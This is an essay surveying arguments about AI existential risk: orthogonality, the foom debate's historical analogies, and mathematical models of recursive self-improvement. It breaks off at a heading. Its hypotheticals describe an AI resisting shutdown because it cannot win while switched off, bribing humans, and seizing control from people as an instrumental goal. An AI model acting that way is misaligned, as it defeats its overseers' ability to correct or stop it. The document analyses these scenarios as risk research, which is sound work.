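The goals premise is usually supported by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards it. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to reason about how to achieve goals, and the thesis is hard to deny in that sense. A programmer can make a chess program look for the fastest way to lose instead of the fastest way to win, and it will search just as well.

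*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects, much as Garfinkel does, that writers defend the thesis only as a claim about what is possible and then rely on a stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticised the standard argument differently. They reduced it to two premises, first that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They thought both premises were true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" meant something different in each. This is the fallacy of equivocation, as in "feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark".

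Müller and Cannon argued that "intelligence" in the premise about losing control means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the orthogonality thesis, they argued, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They then considered what follows if both premises are about general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this was a poor way to spend a life, and a system that exceeds people in virtually all domains should also be able to reconsider its goals.

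If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, threatens nobody because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compared the two kinds of program to a foot soldier, who carries out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They imagined an improved program, AlphaGo+++, that can think "I can win if I pay the human a bribe" but supposedly cannot think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They asked why a program that can take such a wide view of its situation would not also question its own goal.

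Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agreed that a superintelligent AI could think about its final goal, but said it would need some standard for judging whether another goal was better. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It still wants paperclips while deciding, so it will choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which in most situations is its current one. The exceptions are unusual, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switches, and promising a mountain of paperclips if it does.

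Häggström also distinguished being able to consider a statement from coming to believe it. A very intelligent AI can consider the statement that the moon is made of green cheese, but will not believe it. Similarly, AlphaGo+++ can consider whether killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it will conclude that the killing is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "increases suffering", it may agree that the killing is bad and carry on anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

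This answers the objection that the line is arbitrary. The program needs only its existing goal and facts about the world to work out that it can't win while switched off. Deciding that winning isn't worth pursuing requires some other standard, which more facts won't necessarily supply.

However, Häggström's reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them would move the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubted that all of them were true. He admitted that his defence was somewhat circular, since he had assumed that an AI can have a stable final goal, which was part of what was in dispute. An AI that acted on objective morality might also still endanger people. If that morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might replace human brains with something that produces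 pleasure more efficiently.

The assumption of a stable goal also matters in practice. Häggström thought that people revise their goals partly because they are unclear about what they want. An AI trained on human writing might be similarly unclear, and reflection could then change its behaviour a good deal, for better or worse.

### The argument with one meaning throughout

One way to test whether a word hides a gap in an argument is to remove it. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, removes "intelligence" from sentences about AI. For example, the claim that an AI will "use its superhuman intelligence" to work out what humanity wants becomes the claim that it will work out what humanity wants. The shorter version shows that nobody has explained how the AI would do this. We can rewrite the risk argument similarly, replacing "intelligence" with "ability", meaning skill at finding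 and carrying out effective means to a goal, across most of the tasks that give people control over the world.

1. Developers may build an AI system with more of this ability than any group of people that might try to stop it.
2. A system can have this ability with many different final goals, and developers may fail to give it goals that people would accept.
3. For many of those goals, taking control away from people would be an effective means.
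4. So developers may build a system that takes control away from people.

"Ability" has the same meaning in every line, so Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation does not apply to this version. They themselves accepted that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, although they would not call it superintelligence. But the rewriting makes it clearer what has to be shown. The orthogonality thesis supports only the first half of line 2, and the second half is a prediction about engineering. Line 3 is a form of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad disputes. Line 1 already includes power, so accepting it requires evidence about tasks such as hacking, persuasion and running organisations. An argument for an intelligence explosion would also need the premises that AI research is one of these tasks and that each gain makes the next come faster.

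Conceptual analysis can show that a set of claims is consistent, or that an argument depends on a word with two meanings, but it can't show how fast an AI will improve or how large its advantage will be. Ten more bits of optimization power might take an hour of research or a decade. Häggström claimed only that his analysis left the risk above zero. He also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but he based that estimate on a separate, book-length argument.

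## Analogies from evolution and the history of technology

People on both sides of the foom debate drew on human evolution, the growth of the world economy and the history of technology as past cases in which something became much more capable. A past case is useful evidence only if it resembles AI in the respect that matters, and the debaters often disagreed about which respect that was.

### Humans and chimpanzees

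The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, and by Yudkowsky's figure the two species share about 95 percent of their genetic material. A flattened human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would cover four sheets of letter paper and a chimpanzee's would cover one, according to Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy*. Yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky inferred that a modest change in a brain can vastly increase power. If so, an AI slightly beyond the best humans might soon be as far ahead of them as they are ahead of chimpanzees. The analogy therefore supports the headroom and power premises.

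Yudkowsky made this case in "Surprised by Brains", a post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never seen intelligence. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic has seen only natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years to do such work, and assumes that the Believer must mean a speed advantage of perhaps 50 percent. The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees, which share 95 percent of the human genome, should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. His extrapolation is sensible given everything he knows, but it is completely wrong. However, Yudkowsky chose a case whose outcome his readers already knew, and the Skeptic would be right in a similar dialogue about an invention that failed.

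Yudkowsky's own explanation was a cascade, in which one improvement leads to another. Modelling other minds might have led our ancestors to model their own, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded anyone clever enough to outwit rivals. In his account, hominids "fell up the stairs" even though natural selection didn't speed up. He offered this as a guess, and noted that he had a sample of one and that evolution works very differently from human thought.

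The AI researcher Richard Ngo once found the argument fairly compelling but changed his mind after studying the details. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he said that human abilities grew rapidly partly because of a sharp shift in culture, and that AI training will involve no such shift. People much like us lived for over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote, and an engineer today is powerful mainly because she inherits what others discovered. An AI trained on human writing gets much of that inheritance at the start, so it can't gain it a second time by becoming slightly cleverer. But culture can't explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees raised among people don't become engineers, so the difference in brains must matter too.

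Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages humans lacked, since developers may be able to run more and more of an AI, while nobody can join several human brains together. Ngo replied that it was hard to make trained neural networks use more computing power. Yudkowsky expected somebody to invent designs that could do this, and developers have since built models that reason for longer on harder problems.

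Yudkowsky also warned against treating culture as a unique event. He argued that the history of AI looks simple only because we don't know it yet, so we should guess that it will contain strange thresholds of its own. Ngo expected few of these thresholds to matter, because people will generally do whatever AI systems can't. For example, if an AI can write programs but not test them, a programmer will do the testing. An AI that then learns to test will save some wages rather than create a software industry overnight. Culture changed early humans abruptly because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for weaker systems, but he expected a sufficiently powerful AI to bypass the human economy entirely.

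Paul Christiano questioned the inference from evolution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could make them much better at both. AI developers, however, are already trying to make their systems useful, so they will probably have found the easy improvements before AI reaches the human level. This argument depends on what developers train for. If they train a system to predict text without directly training it for scientific research, its research ability could still jump, and Yudkowsky's warning about thresholds would apply.

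Hanson objected to the locality premise. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy the innovations in human brains. Among humans, inventions have spread by imitation and communication as well as by conquest, which has limited the lead of whoever had them first. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a human can't install a better cortical algorithm. That explains how people could fall behind AI systems in general, but it doesn't show that one AI would leave the others behind. For the locality premise, the most important difference between human evolution and AI development is the barrier between species. For the headroom and power premises, it is the culture that AI systems start with.

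### The growth of the world economy

Hanson preferred to extrapolate from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he described total world production since two million BC as a series of growth modes, periods in which the economy doubles at a steady rate. Most of his 54 data points came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked out early production from population estimates. Hanson found that three modes fitted the record well.

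| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145-fold |

The model's doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is shorter than the roughly 15 years the economy was actually taking to double, because in the model the industrial revolution is a slow transition that would be only half complete in 2020. To predict the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by about as much as it had before. Dividing 6.3 years by the earlier speedups of 145 and 250 gives doubling times of 2.3 and 1.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

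These numbers depend heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponential terms, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. Its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to four years. He then tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term model predicted that production would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its dates for the next transition also depended on the method of counting. Some methods gave dates from 2067 to 2120, but another gave 1976 and 1996, when no such transition had occurred. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

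He was bolder in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular version of the argument in IEEE Spectrum. There he expected the economy to double every week to month because, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold if the earlier pattern held. Dividing the present doubling time of about 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his shorter figures seem to rely on the model's doubling time of about six years, which the world economy has never reached.

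The same history can also look like one accelerating curve. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. By its estimate, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast, leaving out random shocks and depreciation. Under this rule, production becomes infinite in finite time, with a median date of 2047. Since infinite production is physically impossible, Roodman concluded only that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could implode as well as grow enormously. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population in 1960 and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1 percent a year.

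Growth forecasts depend partly on how far back the forecaster looks. Someone who looks only at recent history will expect neither a jump nor an explosion. American production per person has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and Roodman thought it reasonable on such evidence to expect world growth of 2.5 percent a year or less. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* contrasts the roughly constant growth rate since 1900 with the large increase in growth rates over the longer record. *A note on historical economic growth* adds that modern growth could result from either continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth.

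Economic history gives some support to the compounding premise, since larger economies have more people to invent things, and their inventions help the economy grow. It counts against the locality premise, because early adopters seem to have gained less from each transition than from the one before, as Hanson observed in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). The most important difference from AI is that new workers and inventors have always been people, who take about twenty years to raise, whereas developers can copy a program in minutes. This could allow much faster growth than any past mode, although the copies would still need computers, electricity and useful work.

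### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to test the idea that a small group could gain a huge lead by improving its own tools. Tools often help people make better tools, as when a machinist uses a lathe to make parts for a more accurate lathe. Hanson argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

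Hanson said the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

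Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, and later wrote a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He attributed the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains largely to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but doesn't change the user's brain. Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson would treat a mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex.

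Yudkowsky used the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 to illustrate how much the strength of a feedback loop can matter. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. If *k* is 0.5, 100 splits cause 50 more, then 25, and the total never passes 200. If *k* is above the threshold of 1, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died out. On this view, Engelbart's team was far below the equivalent threshold, and an AI that improved its own reasoning might be above it.

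Yudkowsky conceded that the reactor was an inexact analogy. Each neutron does much the same thing as the last, but an AI has to find a new improvement every time, so nobody can calculate its *k* as Fermi did. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

Engelbart's failure is evidence against both compounding and locality, but it is a single case, and most such plans could fail even if a few succeed. The most important difference is that Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people, while an AI that does research could improve the thinking itself.

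### Sudden jumps in technology

The foom debate used few examples, and each side chose its own. The research project AI Impacts later searched more systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that might have improved suddenly, chose ways to measure them, and collected historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

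The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's output has been rising by 2 units a year and was last recorded at 600. Five years later a new machine produces 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it came to at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

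| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
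| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for likely cases, and Discover reported that they even offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore treated its results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, separately examined 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. The author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests, which would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and suspected that even this was too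 high. Jumps may also be more common than AI Impacts found, because it studied some trends only for short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

The size of a jump also depends on what the researcher measures. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than earlier explosives of the same weight, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The first transatlantic telegraph was faster than a ship only for messages shorter than about 1,400 words, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported more jumps in particular features of products, such as size, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. An AI could likewise improve suddenly on one test without suddenly becoming more useful or powerful.

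How large a jump looks depends just as much on the curve one expected. Grace found that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if ship sizes had been following an accelerating curve like Roodman's. That curve fitted British warships well and implied arbitrarily large ships in the late 1860s, but about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, which had lost money for years.

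Two of the trends concerned AI. The best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, made no such jump either, although the researchers had only two earlier years for comparison. Grace noticed that jumps often came with lasting changes in the speed of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. A sudden advance in AI might therefore be a reason to expect further fast progress, though Grace said this pattern needed checking.

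The study is relevant mainly to the locality premise, because a project that makes a sudden jump can get far ahead of its rivals. It provides little evidence about compounding, because none of the ten jumps came from a technology that did its own research. This is the most important difference from the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Suppose someone in 1918 wanted to predict the fastest Atlantic crossing of 1919. Passenger ships had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, so a forecaster who used ships would have predicted a small improvement, while one who used aeroplanes would have predicted a huge one. Both had real data, but the aeroplane forecast would have been closer. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four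 times the record speed of the liners. More data on ships would not have helped a forecaster see this coming, because the relevant facts were that aeroplanes were already much faster than ships and would soon be able to fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping.

Hanson reached different conclusions from different reference classes. His analysis of growth modes suggested that the world economy might change dramatically within a century. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, which predates the current generation of AI systems, he compared AI with earlier waves of excitement about it and with innovation in general, which mostly comes in small pieces. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and was unlikely to arrive without much warning.

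The choice of cases had an even larger effect on the argument about locality. Hanson's list of great transitions included the arrival of human brains, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard, and when he asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier world takeovers, he said he wasn't thinking of farming or industry. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth and that humans had displaced chimpanzees. The newcomer therefore took over in both the origin of life and the rise of humans, while no single group took over through farming or industry. The takeover rate is 100% for the first two cases, zero for the other two and one half for all four, but that last figure means little when the forecaster has chosen the list.

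Hanson attributed the difference to how easily others could copy an innovation. If he was right, locality depends on how easily one AI project can copy another's improvements, and neither list of past takeovers can show that.

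## Mathematical models of self-improvement

The analogies with evolution and economic growth do not settle whether improvements to AI will compound, because they do not show how quickly further improvements will become harder to find. Writing the premise as an equation makes that question precise, because the writer must state how much each improvement helps with the next. Other people can then check what follows from that assumption.

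### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's passage as an argument with numbered premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+, unless something such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research prevents it.

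The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the more intelligent system can design. Under this thesis, if people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on, so intelligence doubles about every seven generations. But if each gain is only half as large as the last (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), even infinitely many generations end up only about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument.

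The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each takes two years, a gain of 10 percent per generation is ordinary exponential growth of about 5 percent a year. Chalmers got much faster growth by adding the speed explosion, an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and thinks twice as fast. The successor needs one calendar year for the next design, the machine after that needs six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

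### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what return an AI gets on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning using its thinking to improve its thinking. He used Fermi's reactor, with its threshold at *k* = 1, to label three possible answers.

If *k* is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose an AI gains log₁₀(*w*) units of ability from *w* units of work. A million units of work gives it 6 units of ability, and adding those 6 to the original million raises the gain only to about 6.000003. In such a world, millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one such machine.

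If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". People have long reinvested their discoveries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, which Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson, AI would gradually raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky himself thought *k* could be far above 1, because an AI, unlike a human inventor, can improve its own mind.

The reactor also shows that the strength of a feedback loop is separate from the time each cycle takes. Most of its neutrons appeared immediately, but about 0.6 percent came later from decaying fragments. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Because growth depended on them, the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

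Since nobody could calculate *k* for AI, Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write down their return-on-investment curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

### A simple model

Recent attempts to model self-improvement usually start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and let *R* be research effort.

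1. Software improves at a proportional rate *g* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β), where *c* is a constant.
2. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *R* = *K* × *S*, where *K* depends on the chips.
3. Putting this into the first equation gives *g* = *c* × *K*^λ × *S*^(λ−β).
4. When *S* doubles, *g* therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

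The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If it is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29 percent for the same research effort. When research is automated, better software makes the remaining problems harder but also supplies more researchers.

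In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) points out that this is really a model of an explosion in labour. *S* determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, while each researcher stays as clever as before. He regards the model as a rough lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Suppose the first doubling takes one year. The table compares a case where λ is 0.1 larger than β with one where it is 0.1 smaller.

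| | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.933 years | 1.07 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 1.87 years |
| First three doublings together | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | 14.9 years | Never |

In the first case, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the total time for all the doublings is finite, at 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times the length of the first. In the second case, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

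A small difference in how well researchers work in parallel is enough to separate the two cases. If β is 0.55, the first case needs a λ of 0.65 and the second a λ of 0.45. Doubling the research effort would then speed up progress by 57 percent in the first case and 37 percent in the second. The intuition that AI will "obviously" speed up its own development is not precise enough to show which figure is right. A short record of progress wouldn't show it either, since the two cases are less than half a year apart after three doublings.

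However, software also improves quickly in the case without an explosion, becoming about 1,500 times as efficient after 15 years. If a hundredfold improvement were enough to make AI dangerous, both cases would reach that point within eight or nine years.

Researchers often combine the two exponents into the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency can also grow steadily only when the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. λ times the growth rate of *R* must then equal β times the growth rate of *S*, so *S* grows λ/β times as fast as *R*. In the two examples, *r* is 1.18 and 0.82. Estimating *r* from real records is difficult, and even an exact value would not determine the pace of improvement. With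 λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and infinitely many doublings take about 15 times as long as the first. Halving both exponents leaves *r* unchanged but raises the total to about 29 times as long as the first doubling.

### Generation time

The infinity in the first case comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In practice a laboratory trains a system, tests it and then uses it to help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it largely determines whether growth to infinity in finite time is even mathematically possible.

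Suppose an AI has an ability of 1 and improves each year by the square of its current ability. If the improvement is continuous, its ability reaches infinity after one year. If the AI gets each year's improvement only at the end of the year, its ability still grows very quickly, from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it is always finite.

Ord proved that ability in such a model can reach infinity by a fixed date only if it grows without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. If successive generations take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, so even a gain of one point per generation is enough. But if they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no gain per generation, however large, can produce infinity by a fixed date.

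Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Ord notes that some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold (the program that gives it tools and instructions). But he expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce a better AI, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

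A minimum generation time changes the first worked case less than one might expect. Suppose each doubling needs one generation and no generation can take less than six months. The doublings still speed up for the first seven and a half years, by which time software is about 1,000 times as efficient. After that, efficiency doubles every six months. By the date when efficiency became infinite in the original model, software is about 33 million times as efficient as at the start. Ord expects roughly this sequence if each generation brings a constant percentage gain, with growth speeding up as machines replace people, then staying exponential at a faster rate, and finally levelling off as AI approaches some upper limit.

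He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. One example is *dA/dt = A × log(A)*, which could describe a group of *A* AI researchers who each contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, because they learn a little from one another. Starting from 10, *A* reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. In the usual continuous models, this kind of growth falls in a very narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If generation times have a minimum, all growth that is faster than exponential is of this kind.

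Rising growth rates alone don't show that a measure of AI will become infinite at some date. If the measure grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite on every date. Ord doesn't find this very reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times as fast with no further acceleration, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

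### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dropped this assumption and examined how much research gains in practice from more capable AI. They wanted to know when there would be self-sustaining acceleration, their term for progress that keeps speeding up without additional staff, training computers or other outside inputs.

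Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three elasticities is above 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first is the return to research, *r*, which equals λ/β when those exponents are constant. The second is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes as software efficiency rises. In the simple model, the last two multiply to exactly 1, so the condition reduces to *r* > 1.

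To quantify the condition, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They assumed a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. Based on the relation between scores and computing power, they estimated that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15 percent.

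Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with reports from the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a productivity increase of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues considered the fourfold figure very likely too high, but even that figure gives a loop only a little over half as strong as the threshold requires.

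But this is an average over more than a year, and they thought the benefit of each point was rising. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain were twofold instead, each would be worth about 9 percent again.

The result also depends on the return to research. The same paper cites an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year when one counts every stage of development. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent exceeds it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was too weak in 2026, though it is much more useful for showing which numbers would change the answer.

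### Self-amplification and speed

A feedback loop can be strong while progress is slow, or weak while progress is fast. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separated the two by asking what happens after a small improvement. He defined a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity if nothing limited the gain. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, so it is 0.5 if a laboratory has the staff and computers to use only half of the gain. How quickly research gets harder as AI improves is σ. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the simple model, with capability measured by the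 logarithm of *S*, *a* is λ, σ is β and χ is 1, so R_AI equals *r*.

In this model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R_AI, because people also use up the easy improvements faster. Burtsev therefore warns against inferring self-amplification from a steep benchmark curve. A loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

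He illustrated this with simulated histories that all have the same upper limit on capability. His scale puts present AI at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or broadly human-level AI) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the upper limit at 1.

| Scenario | Value of *a* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| R_AI always below 1 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
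| R_AI briefly above 1 | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Longer self-amplification | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These runs are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, had no measurements of *a*, and set the two thresholds arbitrarily. But they show that feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one, and that a loop can speed up progress without amplifying itself. Superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner in the scenario where R_AI never reaches 1. In every scenario with feedback, R_AI ends up below 1 because research becomes very hard near the limit. A new scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another burst.

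The delay between an improvement and its effect on the next round of research again limits how fast self-improvement can go. In Burtsev's model, if R_AI is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the effect of a small improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however many researchers a laboratory has.

The model is also relevant to the locality premise, because several laboratories may be able to sustain the process together when none could alone. Suppose each of three laboratories reproduces 60 percent of an improvement internally and picks up another 25 percent from each of the other two. The number for each laboratory alone is 0.6, but for the three together it is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. This resembles Hanson's picture of an AI sector that grows very quickly as a whole while no project gets far ahead. Among Burtsev's simulated industries, the one with the most sharing had the shortest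 interval between AGI and superintelligence, even though he gave it the least research effort.

### Thorstad's objections

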